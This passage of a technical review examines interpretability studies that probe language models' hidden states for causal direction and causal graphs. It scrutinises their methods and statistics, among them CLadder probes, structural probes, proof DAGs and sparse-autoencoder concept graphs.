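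A trained probe gave a clearer sign that models can encode information that their predictions don't reflect. *John praised Mary because he?* (Kementchedjhieva, Anderson and Søgaard, 2021) compared six models with human scores for 305 verbs. The original GPT's predictions correlated with the human scores at only 0.22, but a linear regression trained on the model's vectors for half the verbs reached a correlation of 0.67 on the other half.

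Such a probe detects a fact about a word. A model can store, as part of the meaning of "frightened", that the subject is the likely cause, without representing what happened between Sally and Mary. Kementchedjhieva and colleagues found signs of this when they added explicit reasons. In "John criticised Mary because he was fed up", the verb suggests that Mary is the cause, but the stated reason concerns John. The four models whose predictions followed the verbs most closely made more mistakes on such sentences than on sentences where the verb and the reason agreed.

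Later behavioural evidence is also mixed. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) reports that ChatGPT and Vicuna, an open-weight chatbot, are sensitive to the difference between "scare" and "fear". *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility* (2025) reports that larger models are more likely to behave like people with these verbs, depending on the prompt. But in *Implicit causality in GPT-2*, Huynh, Lentz and van Miltenburg (2022) had the model complete explanations and asked people to rate how reasonable they were. Only 32 percent received an average rating of at least 4 out of 5. In one failure, a woman surprised a man because "he was wearing a black suit and a black tie". Many of the failures would not have been apparent from the pronoun alone.

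### "Probing" without hidden states

Some papers use "probing" for any systematic test of a model. In *Probing Causality Manipulation of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2024) tested models' answers rather than their hidden states. They took Chinese medical sentences with known causes and effects, altered some, and asked models whether the causal claims were right. The simplest alteration swaps the two events in a sentence such as "Ingesting lactulose causes diarrhea". Another shuffles all the events in a passage. A third exchanges the effects in two true statements, so that lactulose is said to cause blindness and methanol to cause diarrhea.

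Zhang and colleagues scored the answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect classification. GPT-4 scored 0.33 on swapped events, 0.45 on shuffled ones and 0.39 on exchanged ones. When they also gave it the most relevant original sentences, its score rose to 0.71 on swapped events and 0.66 on shuffled ones, but fell slightly to 0.37 on exchanged ones. They conclude that language models have no specialised way of handling causality and treat it as part of a sentence's overall meaning.

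The scores are compatible with that, but they measure only a model's answers, which could be wrong even if its hidden states contained the right relation. The tasks also differ in more than the causal reasoning they require. Shuffling disrupts the text most, so a model could do comparatively well on it by detecting odd phrasing. A BERT classifier trained on labelled examples did best on the exchanged effects, at 0.76, so those sentences contain something learnable that GPT-4 did not pick up from the prompt. It could be medical knowledge or a trace of the editing.

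### Stories that contradict common sense

Ding and Zhang's *Causal Tongue-Tie* looks for the direction of causation in hidden states. Its stories come from CLadder, the question generator whose yes-or-no questions Clarke and colleagues found so open to shortcuts. The published collection has 10,112 questions: 3,160 on association, 3,160 on intervention and 3,792 on counterfactuals (Vamosi, 2025, *CRAwDAD*). In one question, talent and effort both directly affect admission to elite institutions, and the two have a correlation of −0.66 among admitted students. The model must decide whether talent affects effort. The answer is no, because the correlation arises from looking only at admitted students, among whom the less talented probably worked hard.

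CLadder has three versions, designed to separate reasoning from recall. The first uses causal relations that agree with everyday knowledge. The second replaces a variable with something unrelated, which produces claims such as "ear shape affects lung tar deposits". The third uses invented words, as in "zory affects gwet". GPT-4 originally got 70.4 percent of all the questions right, and Vamosi measured 84.2 percent for Qwen3-32B, an open-weight reasoning model.

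Ding and Zhang took 80 items whose stated evidence contradicts common sense and turned each into a minimal pair of prompts. If the story makes X a cause of Y, one prompt asks whether X causes Y (correct answer yes) and the other asks whether Y causes X (correct answer no). Both prompts contain the same story, so a classifier can't succeed by recognising the topic.

The researchers trained a linear probe on the hidden state of the last token, using only pairs from stories that agree with common sense, and then froze it. In these stories, the text and common sense support the same answer, so the probe might learn to track either. The test stories distinguish the two. By common sense, ear shape doesn't cause lung tar and lung tar doesn't cause ear shape, so a probe that had learned common sense would answer no in both directions and get only half of the pairs' questions right.

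Ding and Zhang tested nine models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The probe's accuracy was at least 0.969 on every one, while the models' own Yes/No answers scored between 0.350 and 0.525. Six of the nine are in this table, with the share of questions to which each model replied "yes":

| Model | Probe accuracy | Yes/No accuracy | Share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.994 | 0.475 | 1.000 |
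| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.994 | 0.500 | 0.700 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.994 | 0.525 | 0.800 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.994 | 0.487 | 0.188 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.925 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.975 | 0.475 | 1.000 |

One proposed explanation is that the model encodes the answer the story supports but reverts to the common-sense answer when it replies. This has been called being "tongue-tied".

### Did the answers revert to common sense?

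The last column of the table fits this explanation badly. Two models answered yes to all 80 questions and scored exactly 0.475, because yes was the right answer to 38 of them. Blind answering fully accounts for these two scores, although Ding and Zhang argue that it would not produce the low scores. Qwen2.5-32B mostly answered no and scored about the same.

Qwen2.5-7B scored only 0.537 on the stories that agree with common sense, where a model relying on common sense should do well. Clarke and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-3B scored 52.1 percent on nearly 10,000 CLadder questions of every kind. The simplest explanation is that these models could not answer CLadder's questions in this format, whatever the story said.

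The two accuracies also seem to cover different questions. The probe's accuracy of 0.994 is 159 out of 160, and no score out of 80 rounds to that, so it must count both prompts of each pair. The Yes/No scores are all multiples of 1/80, and yes is the correct answer to 38 of those 80 questions, whereas in the pairs yes is correct for every question in the story's direction. Ding and Zhang seem to have compared a probe for the direction of a causal arrow with answers to CLadder's own questions, many of which ask about probabilities. If so, the gap of 0.5 is partly due to a difference in difficulty.

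A more useful comparison is between two ways of asking the models about causal direction. When asked whether X caused Y, Qwen2.5-7B correctly said yes for only 26 percent of the stories that contradict common sense. When asked to choose between "X → Y" and "Y → X", it was right 98.8 percent of the time. For Qwen2.5-72B the figures were 69 and 100 percent. So the models have the information about the direction stated in the story and can report it, but their accuracy depends on how the question is asked.

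Some of that variation may be reasonable. When asked whether X was a "real" cause of Y, Qwen2.5-72B answered yes for only 24 percent of the stories. Someone who has just read that ear shape affects lung tar might well answer no if asked whether it is a real cause. Ding and Zhang count that as wrong because they want the answer that holds in the story. But conflict with common sense cannot explain all the wrong answers. Qwen2.5-7B without instruction training answered yes to the plain question for 31 percent of the stories that contradict common sense and for only 39 percent of those that agree with it.

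In the choice between two arrows, the correct answer was always option A, so a model biased toward A would appear to know the answer. This bias probably doesn't explain the result, because Ding and Zhang also offered "A. Yes" and "B. No", with A again correct, and Qwen2.5-7B scored below 40 percent. Even so, swapping the options would have been an easy check. Adding worked examples with written-out reasoning also raised the same model's score on the question about real causes from 11 to 79 percent. The researchers attribute most of this gain to a rule that the examples convey about how to answer.

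All the models in the experiment are now fairly weak, and the strongest current models do much better on CLadder. Newer open-weight models might show a similar gap on CounterBench, a set of counterfactual questions with abstract variable names. Clarke and colleagues found that even frontier models score between 48.6 and 52.2 percent on it.

### Erasing, pushing and swapping

Ding and Zhang also changed the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B to see whether it uses the direction they had found. For each pair of commonsense prompts, they subtracted one hidden state from the other. They then found the single direction along which these differences are largest, and removed each state's component along it:

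h′ = h − (v · h)v

where v is the direction, with length 1. To measure the effect they used the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities for the two prompts, which is zero when the probabilities are identical. On 30 pairs, removing v reduced the divergence by 96.3 percent. A direction built in the same way from stories with invented words reduced it by 31.7 percent, and a random direction made practically no difference.

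Ding and Zhang take this as evidence that the model uses the direction when it compares the two questions, but they built v from the differences between paired prompts. Suppose the states for two paired prompts are (4, 1) and (−4, 1.1). Their difference lies almost entirely along the first coordinate, and removing that coordinate leaves (0, 1) and (0, 1.1). The two outputs will then be nearly the same, whatever the first coordinate stood for. The experiment took place in the last of the model's 28 layers, after which only a rescaling and the output matrix remain, so the model had almost no way to restore the difference. The result shows that the states of paired prompts differ mostly along one direction in that layer, which could stand for causation, the order of words in the question, or a leaning towards yes or no. Removing a random direction, as the control did, was bound to have little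 effect, because a random direction in a space of several thousand dimensions contains almost none of any given difference.

Another control used LEACE, which changes hidden states as little as possible while preventing any linear probe from predicting a label from them. If the output depended on the information that the probe reads, erasing it should have removed most of the divergence, but the reported reduction was only 21.6 percent. The procedure that finds v looks for large differences regardless of their sign, so v need not point the same way for every pair or match the probe's direction. LEACE may also have erased the label incompletely because it had so few examples.

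Ding and Zhang next changed only the component along v. For the stories that contradict common sense, they set it to its average value for commonsense stories, and in another run to two standard deviations above that average. Qwen2.5-7B answered 40 of the 80 questions correctly before the change, 41 with the average value and 39 with the higher one. Ding and Zhang rightly report no detectable effect without concluding that there is none. I would expect little effect, since v separates the two questions of a pair rather than commonsense stories from the others, and the averages for the two kinds of story differ by only about half a standard deviation. A more direct test would give each prompt the value from its partner and check whether the answer reverses. Their methods section describes this test, but their results do not include it.

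In the last intervention, the researchers replaced the whole last-token hidden state on 42 questions that the model had answered wrongly. The replacement came from a commonsense question that the model had answered correctly, usually one with the same type of causal graph.

| State copied in | Answers corrected, out of 42 |
|---|---|
| The question's own | 0 |
| Original plus the average difference from the donors | 8 |
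| A random other question's | 13 |
| A matched commonsense question's | 24 |

Ding and Zhang again swapped the full state in the last layer at the last token, and the model computes its next word only from that state. After the swap, its output must therefore be the same as for the donor question, whatever the recipient's story says. The full state does carry enough information to correct more than half of the mistakes, as Ding and Zhang conclude, but that information is the donor's answer. The 24 corrections are the cases in which the two questions happened to have the same right answer, and tossing a coin would have corrected 21 on average.

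This result cannot show whether the model's hidden state contained a usable signal on the question it got wrong. Showing that would require taking the signal from the same question. A researcher could save the hidden state at an earlier layer while the model correctly chooses between two causal arrows, copy it into the run where the model must answer yes or no, and check whether the answer matches the story when the first run's own reply would have been different.

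### What the probe might be reading

The interventions don't undermine the probe's high accuracy, but they leave open what the probe has found. It probably hasn't just memorised pairs of events. Ding and Zhang ran a control task in which each pair of events got a random label, shared by both of its prompts. The control probes scored 0.64 to 0.69, which put selectivity between 0.30 and 0.36. Those scores are fairly high for random labels, even though only 13 of the 31 pairs occurred in both training and testing. If those pairs were equally common in the test, a probe that remembered all 13 and guessed the rest would score 13/31 + ½ × 18/31, or about 0.71, so the control probes memorised nearly everything they could. Memorising pairs doesn't help with the real labels, however, because the two prompts of a pair mention the same events and need opposite answers.

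The choice of layer doesn't matter much either. According to the main text, the researchers chose the best layer on commonsense items, but according to an appendix, they chose it by accuracy on the test items. With layers 8 and 16 fixed in advance, every model still scored at least 0.919.

Word order is harder to rule out. CLadder's stories state the graph in sentences like "Talent and effort both have direct effects on admission", with the cause first. Questions in the causal direction keep this order and reversed questions flip it, so a probe could get every item right by detecting whether the orders match. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that their labels partly coincide with the format of the question. The probe may be using word order, since it already decoded the direction with an accuracy of 0.988 at layer 4 of Qwen2.5-7B, which is early for a model to have interpreted a causal story.

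The introductory example in their paper, in which smoking prevents lung cancer, raises a separate problem. Prevention reverses the sign of an effect but not its direction, since smoking still acts on cancer. A probe that distinguishes "X causes Y" from "Y causes X" has not learned to distinguish causing from preventing.

Rewording the prompts gives some evidence about whether the probes depend on word order. The researchers wrote five templates, including a passive one, an indirect one and a Chinese one. Probes trained and tested on the same template scored at least 0.963. Probes tested on a different template from the one they were trained on averaged only 0.672, and several combinations were at chance. A probe trained on the original wording scored 0.838 on the passive version, but the reverse scored 0.500.

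If the passive question puts the effect first, as in "Is lung tar caused by ear shape?", a probe that only compared word order should get it systematically wrong. The score of 0.838 is therefore evidence that the probe uses more than order. The score of 0.500 the other way round shows that the probes don't all find the same thing. Ding and Zhang call the direction "template-conditioned". A model could still represent causation the same way across all templates, because a probe trained on a single template might learn something easier. To find a shared direction, one would train on several templates and test on another.

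They also applied the CLadder probe to questions from CounterBench, separately for variables with a direct link ("adjacent") and for variables linked through others ("transitive"):

| Layer of Qwen2.5-7B | CounterBench, adjacent | CounterBench, transitive | CLadder, commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.556 | 0.506 | 0.988 |
| 8 | 0.650 | 0.700 | 0.975 |
| 16 | 0.506 | 0.606 | 0.994 |
| 20 | 0.769 | 0.894 | 0.981 |
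| 24 | 0.844 | 0.913 | 0.981 |
| 28 | 0.725 | 0.850 | 0.950 |

All six probes look equally good on CLadder. On CounterBench, the probes from layers 4 and 16 are close to guessing, while the one from layer 24 does well. The researchers chose layer 24 after seeing these results, so 0.844 and 0.913 are somewhat optimistic, but the probes from layers 20 and 28 also transfer, so luck is an unlikely explanation. This is the paper's best evidence of a signal that doesn't depend on particular words. It appears late in the network, whereas the signal that the probes use to solve CLadder is already present at layer 4.

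The signal the probe picks up may not be causal. The random forest that Clarke and colleagues trained on CLadder got 79.1 percent on CounterBench, so shortcuts can carry over from one benchmark to the other. Their classifier answered the benchmarks' own questions, so its score is only roughly comparable to the probe's. The probe also does better on indirect links than on direct ones. If the probe does detect causation, it detects something closer to "X comes somewhere before Y in the chain" than to "X is a direct cause of Y".

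### Direct causes and common causes

The difference between those two readings matters most when X and Y have a common cause and neither affects the other. In an early test on Qwen2.5-14B, Ding and Zhang gave the probe 20 stories of this kind, and it classified X as a cause of Y in all of them. It did the same for 11 of 20 stories that reported only a correlation. They attribute this to an ambiguity in the template and base their claim on a stricter set of items.

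The stricter set has six families of 24 stories. In the first, an equation makes X a direct cause of Y without causal words. In the second, X and Y have a common cause. The third reports only a correlation, and the fourth uses the word "causes" but gives evidence that contradicts it. In the last two, X and Y occur together equally often, but one family describes a direct cause and the other a common cause, and only the reported result of an intervention distinguishes them. The probe classified every item correctly in both Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-7B.

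Both models also answered these items correctly, saying yes to all 48 stories with a direct cause and no to all 96 without one. The items therefore support the claim that the direction of causation can be read from the hidden states, but they show no gap between the hidden states and the models' answers. That gap appears on the looser items, where word order could explain the probe's success.

Even as evidence of encoding, the perfect scores are weaker than they look, because the right answer is always the same within each family. A probe trained on examples from all six only needs to recognise the type of story. Ding and Zhang checked this by keeping whole families out of training. The probe still got every answer right when they held out the common-cause, correlation and misleading-wording families. When they held out the two matched families, it got only 2 of the 24 direct causes right,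 while the model's own answers stayed perfect. Both results fit a probe that defaults to "no" on unfamiliar kinds of story, since "no" was always correct in the first three families but wrong for the direct causes in the matched ones.

In Ding and Zhang's fourfold scheme, a model that answers correctly without an internal signal is a causal parrot. They reasonably don't apply the label here and attribute the missing signal to a failure of the probe. Their other cases call for the same caution, because whether a model counts as tongue-tied, a parrot or neither depends on which stories the probe was trained on.

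The matched families are still the most promising material in the study. The observed frequencies are the same in both, so a model has to use the result of the intervention to answer correctly. Two models answered correctly in every case. However, a probe could succeed by detecting how the story words that result, and on one unusual phrasing of the correlation stories, accuracy fell to 17 percent for the probe and 38 percent for Qwen2.5-7B itself. If every template included both direct and common causes and described each intervention in several ways, neither the template nor the phrasing would reveal the answer, and a probe would have to detect whether X acts on Y.

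## Can a whole graph be decoded from hidden states?

A probe for whether X causes Y tests one arrow at a time, and its answers for different pairs may not form a coherent graph. Structural probes are used to recover a whole graph from the distances between hidden states. Hewitt and Manning introduced them in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (2019) to study grammar, and researchers have since adapted them to proofs and other reasoning. Other researchers start without a known graph and try to learn one from the hidden states.

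### Distances that match a tree

Linguists often represent a sentence as a tree that links each word to the word it depends on. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post about the method, uses the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". In its tree, "chef" is one link from "was" and "store" is four links away, even though "store" stands right next to "was" in the text. A structural probe is a matrix B, which researchers train so that

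‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of links between words i and j

To reconstruct a new sentence's tree, researchers calculate the distance between every pair of words and keep the links that connect all the words with the smallest total distance.

Squaring the distance makes an exact match possible. Three words in a chain can sit at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), which gives squared distances of 1 for each link and 2 from end to end. The same method works for any tree if each link has its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. With plain distances, an exact match is impossible once a word has three neighbours, because the word would have to lie exactly halfway between every pair of them.

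Hewitt and Manning found suitable matrices for ELMo and BERT but not for their baselines. Distances don't show which of two linked words depends on the other, so they trained another probe to predict each word's depth, or distance from the top of the tree. The deeper word depends on the shallower one.

In a causal graph, we mostly want to know the direction of the links. Rain may wet the path and a wet path may be slippery (X → Y → Z), one confounder may cause two effects (X ← Y → Z), or rain and a sprinkler may both wet the grass (X → Y ← Z). In all three graphs, Y is one link from both X and Z, and X and Z are two links apart, so even a perfect distance probe can't distinguish the graphs. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) raises the same problem for grammar and proposes a probe that also recovers the direction and type of each link.

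A tree is also too simple to represent many causal graphs. The lawn example has arrows between all three pairs of variables, but a tree on three points has only two links.

Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, tested structural probes on Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT, and found that the probes tend to link words close together in the text. In sentences like "The mouse quickly and silently moves", separating the subject and verb by three words lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points. The probes were still far more accurate overall than distances between the unprocessed hidden states. A similar bias could mislead a probe for causal graphs, since writers often put a cause and its effect in neighbouring sentences.

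### Proofs as graphs

In *LLMs Think with DAGs*, Zhong, He and colleagues (2026) use hidden states to apply the idea to reasoning. A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a graph with arrows and no cycles. An earlier study, *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models* (2023), tried to recover reasoning trees from attention instead.

The main dataset, ProofWriter, consists of short texts with facts, rules and a statement to prove. One example states that Fiona is cold and gives five rules: cold people are green, green people are young, people who are green and young are smart, smart people are red, and people who are green and red are nice. The proof that Fiona is nice becomes a graph with an arrow from each premise to the conclusion it supports. A chain runs from "cold" through "green", "young", "smart" and "red" to "nice", and "green" has extra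 arrows to "smart" and "nice".

A statement's depth is its position along the longest path to the final answer, from 0 for "Fiona is cold" to 5 for "Fiona is nice". Zhong and colleagues also define distance by the longest path, so "green" and "nice" are four steps apart even though an arrow connects them directly.

For each statement in the graph, the researchers gave the language model the facts, the rules and that one statement, but no proof. They averaged the hidden states over the statement's tokens to get a vector z, and trained three probes:

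- depth of v = w₁ · z(v)
- distance between u and v = w₂ · |z(u) − z(v)|
- adjacency score of u and v = w₃ · |z(u) − z(v)|

The bars mean the absolute value of each number in the vector. The adjacency score becomes a probability that an arrow links the two statements. All three probes have rank one, so each reduces its input to a single number.

In Qwen3-14B, all three probes did best around layer 25 of 40 and slightly worse in the last layers. The probes placed statements near the start of a proof most easily when reading earlier layers, and statements near the end when reading later ones. For the first of three baselines, the researchers gave the model only the statement, without the facts and rules, and a weak signal remained. A bag-of-words baseline did worse, and shuffling the labels removed nearly all of the signal.

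The baselines show that the probes depend on how the model processes the statement in context, but not that the model has worked out the proof. "Fiona is cold" repeats a sentence from the text word for word, while "Fiona is young" appears nowhere in it. Language models are good at detecting repetition, so a probe could use it to separate many of the given facts from the conclusions. None of the three baselines tests for this, but a classifier that measured the overlap between the statement and the text would.

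To reconstruct a graph, Zhong and colleagues take the statement with the greatest predicted depth as the final answer. They give every other statement one outgoing arrow, to the partner with the highest adjacency score, and then add any further pairs that pass set thresholds for adjacency and distance. They compare the result with the true proof using

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

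where precision is the share of predicted arrows that are correct and recall is the share of true arrows found. F1 was highest over a broad range of middle layers. Recall was always higher than precision, so the reconstructed graphs had most of the right arrows along with a number of false ones. In one example, the graph from layer 22 had five of the six true arrows and few others.

The direction of these arrows comes entirely from the depth probe. Swapping u and v leaves |z(u) − z(v)| unchanged, so the adjacency probe gives the same output whichever statement is the premise. The researchers point every arrow from the shallower statement to the deeper one, so the graph has no cycles, whatever the hidden states contain.

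Depth goes a long way towards determining which statements are linked, too. In the test set, the share of linked pairs was:

| Difference in depth | Pairs | Directly linked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,026 | 90.0 |
| 2 | 4,816 | 10.8 |
| 3 | 3,575 | 10.2 |
| 4 | 2,342 | 8.6 |
| 5 | 1,145 | 7.7 |

Someone who knew only the depth of each statement could draw an arrow between every two statements whose depths differ by one. Of these arrows, 90 percent would be correct, and they would include 82 percent of the true ones, for an F1 of about 0.86. A good reconstruction could therefore come from a model that represents only how far along the argument each statement is.

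To show more than that, the adjacency probe would have to distinguish linked pairs from unlinked pairs with the same difference in depth. Zhong and colleagues scored these groups separately, but they rescaled each group's results from 0 to 1 across the layers, so their plot shows which layers are best for each group but not how well the probe does there.

They also tracked the reconstructed graphs while models wrote out their reasoning. F1 started at a similar level for right and wrong answers, then rose only for the right ones. This could help detect failures, but it is weaker evidence about internal structure, because a correct chain of reasoning usually states the steps of the proof, and a probe can recover the graph from text the model has already written.

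### Steering towards the right proof

To test whether this structure affects the answer, the researchers edited the hidden states of Qwen3-4B at layer 21. They let the model write 384 tokens, found where it had mentioned statements from the proof, and moved the hidden states there slightly in the direction that brought the three probes' predictions closer to the true graph. The model then continued from the edited states. In some runs they repeated the edit after 1,024 and 2,048 tokens. They used 121 questions that the model had originally answered wrongly and 121 that it had answered correctly, with three attempts at each:

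| Edits after | Originally wrong: now correct, out of 363 | Originally right: still correct, out of 363 |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 47 | 332 |
| 384 tokens | 63 | 331 |
| 384 and 1,024 tokens | 71 | 336 |
| 384, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens | 73 | 334 |

The largest gain, 55 percent in relative terms, raises accuracy on the originally wrong questions only from 13 to 20 percent. If we treat all 363 attempts as independent, the gain from a single edit is about 1.7 standard errors and the largest gain is about 2.6. The edits were at most a thousandth of the length of the hidden states, and they did not harm the answers that were already right.

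The researchers compared their edit only with no edit. Comparing it with a random edit of the same size, or with an edit towards the graph of a different proof, would show whether the gain depends on the correct graph. They also combined all three probes, so we can't tell which of them mattered. Testing an edit that used only the depth probe would help.

Even with these controls, the arrows would mean that a premise supports a conclusion, which is different from causing it. Someone who sees wet grass and knows that the sprinkler was off can conclude that it rained. The arrow in that proof goes from wet grass to rain, the reverse of the causal arrow. Many proofs follow the order of causes, but training a probe on proofs doesn't train it to distinguish support from causation.

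Zhong and colleagues' programming dataset comes closer to causal structure. An arrow in its graphs can mean that one line of a program uses a value that an earlier line computed, so changing the earlier line can change the later line's result. But Zhong and colleagues trained their probes on the correct graph of a reference solution, which may not match the program the model writes.

### Paths through a tree

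In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler structure, the binary tree. They showed language models a drawing of a small tree with randomly numbered nodes and asked for the shortest path from one node to another, sometimes through a specified node. They then trained probes on the hidden states of the nodes in the model's answer to predict each node's depth and the distance between each pair. In a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model based on Qwen, the probes did best in roughly layers 25 to 35 and did better when the model's path was correct.

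The researchers trained the probes on trees with one or two levels below the root. On trees with three or four levels, the distance probe still worked well, but the correlation between predicted and true depth was only about 0.2 to 0.3. The researchers suggest this is because distance is a local relation between nodes, while depth requires a stable reference to the root.

A simpler explanation is that the probe may detect only a node's position in the answer. On a shortest path, the first and fourth nodes are always three links apart, so the distance in the tree equals the distance in the answer. This holds exactly for the half of the examples without a stop, and partly for the rest, where the path can double back. Such a probe could therefore predict distance well, and it would carry over to deeper trees. It would also do better on correct answers, since wrong paths need not match the tree.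 Dawes and colleagues' baseline can't separate the two explanations, because shuffling the nodes of the tree also breaks the link between distance and position. Probing the nodes where they appear in the prompt, before the model has written a path, would avoid the problem.

If so, the depth results better show what the model represents about the tree. They are also the results that matter for direction, because Zhong and colleagues' method relies on depth to orient every arrow.

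Dawes and colleagues also removed the six directions used by their two probes from the hidden states at layer 31. Accuracy fell about as much as when they removed the six directions along which the states varied most over the model's written reasoning. But they had reduced the hidden states to ten directions before training the probes, and those ten contained about 90 percent of the variation. Removing six directions within this space will usually lower accuracy a lot, whether or not they represent a hierarchy.

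On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, removing the distance probe's directions lowered the reasoning model's accuracy by 5.5 percentage points, while removing random directions lowered it by 2.7. In a chat model, the drops were 33.8 and 6.2 points. Random directions are a weak baseline, as in Ding and Zhang's experiment, and Dawes and colleagues acknowledge that correlated structure could explain some of these effects.

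### Learning a graph from stories

All the probes above need the correct graph for training. Causal representation learning attempts something harder, which is to recover both the hidden variables and the arrows between them from measurements that mix the variables together. Chen, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement*, developed a method of this kind called CREATOR and tried it on language models. They assume a linear SCM for the hidden variables y, and a fixed matrix H that turns them into the measurements x:

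x = Hy

The method can find the direction of the arrows because it assumes that the noise terms are independent and that at most one is normally distributed. Suppose X is 1 or −1 depending on a coin toss, and Y = X + U, where U is another such toss. Subtracting from Y the part that X predicts leaves U, which is independent of X. Subtracting from X the part that Y predicts, which is Y/2, leaves (X − U)/2. This remainder depends on Y, because it is 0 when Y is 2 or −2, and 1 or −1 when Y is 0. Only X therefore passes the test for a variable without causes. If the noise were normally distributed, both would pass.

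CREATOR looks for a combination of the measurements that passes this test, then removes its influence from the data and searches again. Repeating these steps puts the variables in causal order. CREATOR then deletes unnecessary arrows by comparing several datasets in which the same arrows have different strengths.

The datasets for the language model experiment were news stories, fairy tales and plain texts, 900 of each, which the researchers generated with GPT-4 and DeepSeek. Each story has a background, a condition and an ending. By common sense, they say, the background influences the condition and both influence the ending. They ran the stories through six language models, compressed the last hidden states to 30 numbers with random matrices, and applied CREATOR. To decide which recovered variable was which, they trained small networks to predict the variables from keywords for each part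 of the story. The table shows which of the expected arrows CREATOR found:

| Model | Background → condition | Condition → ending | Background → ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | yes | yes | yes |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | yes | yes | yes |
| TinyLlama | yes | yes | yes |
| Phi-3-Mini | no | yes | yes |
| GPT-Neo | no | yes | yes |
| BLOOM | yes | no | yes |

An earlier algorithm found all three arrows only for Llama Guard. In this study, an arrow means that one part of a story influences another, so it is the only one of the four studies whose arrows mainly represent causes in the world a text describes.

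The test is easy to pass by luck, though. The expected graph has an arrow between every two variables, so a method that deleted no arrows would only need to put the variables in the right order. If it guessed the order at random, it would get all three arrows right one time in six. With six models, it would succeed on three or more about 6 percent of the time, and the real chance could be higher because the models all read the same stories. Chen and colleagues did not try stories with a different causal graph, such as ones where the background doesn't affect the ending.

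The arrows could instead reflect the order of the text, because stories normally begin with the background and finish with the ending, and the causal mask prevents each token from attending to later ones. Stories that reveal the ending first would help separate the order of events from the order of the text.

A more basic difficulty is that the method uses the language model to measure patterns in the stories. If certain backgrounds tend to go with certain endings across 2,700 stories, anything that records the stories' content well enough could reveal that pattern. To find out what the trained model contributes, Chen and colleagues would need to run CREATOR on word counts or on the hidden states of an untrained network. They call the study a proof of concept, which is about as much as its results can support.

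Scale is also a problem, because existing methods for causal representation learning cannot efficiently handle even hundreds of hidden variables, according to *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025). The paper proposes a linear model meant to scale further, with arrows between concepts at the same token and from earlier tokens to later ones.

### Arrows between internal features

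Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, learned graphs with dozens of variables from GPT-2 Medium. The variables come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents a hidden state as a combination of a few active features from a larger set. This one has 256 features, with 13 active for any one input. They trained it on hidden states from layer 12 of 24, averaged over each question, using 300 questions from each of three reasoning datasets.

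They then fitted a linear SCM to the 64 most frequently active features for each dataset. Penalties kept the number of arrows low and discouraged cycles. The resulting graphs have between 226 and 260 arrows.

To evaluate a graph, Meherab and colleagues define a Causal Fidelity Score. They set one feature to zero and calculate how much the features it points to should change. They divide this effect for features with many outgoing arrows by the effect for random features, cap each ratio at 10, and average the ratios. A score of 1 is no better than chance.

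| How the features are chosen | Average score |
|---|---|
| Causal Concept Graph | 5.65 |
| "Tracing" | 3.38 |
| Strongest activation | 2.48 |
| Random | 1.03 |

These numbers say very little about GPT-2, because the researchers never reran it with a feature removed. They calculated the effects from the fitted graph. If W is the matrix of arrow weights, setting feature i to zero changes the predicted value of feature j by

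cᵢ × Wᵢⱼ

where cᵢ is the activity of feature i. The score therefore measures whether features with many arrows in the graph have large effects according to the same graph. The tracing method doesn't intervene on GPT-2 either. It ranks features by how much their activity varies, so the comparison with it is not a comparison with activation patching.

The cap inflates the score further. Meherab and colleagues note that random features often have no outgoing arrows and so no effect, in which case the ratio is set to its maximum of 10. If this happened in half of the comparisons, and features with many arrows had only 1.3 times the effect of random ones in the other half, the score would be 5.65. They conclude that the true score is probably even higher, but dividing by an effect of zero doesn't give a meaningful ratio. The same problem should raise the random method's score well above 1, so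 the reported 1.03 is hard to understand.

The results for LogiQA, a dataset of logic problems, are the clearest sign that the score does not measure reasoning. The dataset stores its passages in a separate field, so the prompts contained almost no words. Yet the score was the highest of the three, at 5.77, and the researchers interpret the graph's chain-like shape as reflecting sequential deduction.

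The arrows also can't show that one internal feature drives another, as they are meant to, because all the features come from the output of layer 12, which GPT-2 computes from layer 11. Changing one of these features can affect later layers, but not another feature in the same layer. The arrows can only summarise which features tend to be active together, perhaps because of something earlier in the network. Even a correct graph of this kind would describe the network's own parts, not the causes in a text.

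*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) takes a more informative approach. It links features in neighbouring layers when their activity has a correlation above 0.9. Because the layers run in order, the earlier feature could influence the later one. The researchers then set groups of linked features to zero while the model runs and measure how its next-token probabilities change. This tests whether a group affects the output, but doesn't test each link separately.

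A graph fitted to recorded activity cannot replace such a test. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) points out that the limits of passive observation apply to internal features too, so their recorded activity does not determine what happens when someone changes them.

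## Does the model use the causal information a probe finds?

A probe can read the direction of causation from a hidden state even if no later part of the network uses that information. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a thought experiment about grammar, in which a language model is given an extra neuron with no outgoing connections. The neuron is 1 when the subject of a sentence is feminine and −1 when it is masculine. Adding it doesn't change the model's output on any input, but a probe can read the subject's gender from it perfectly.

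Real models can carry unused information for more ordinary reasons. Because layers don't overwrite the hidden state, information an early layer needed may still be there when no remaining layer reads it. A probe may also detect a property only because it correlates with another property that the model does need.

### Erasing a direction

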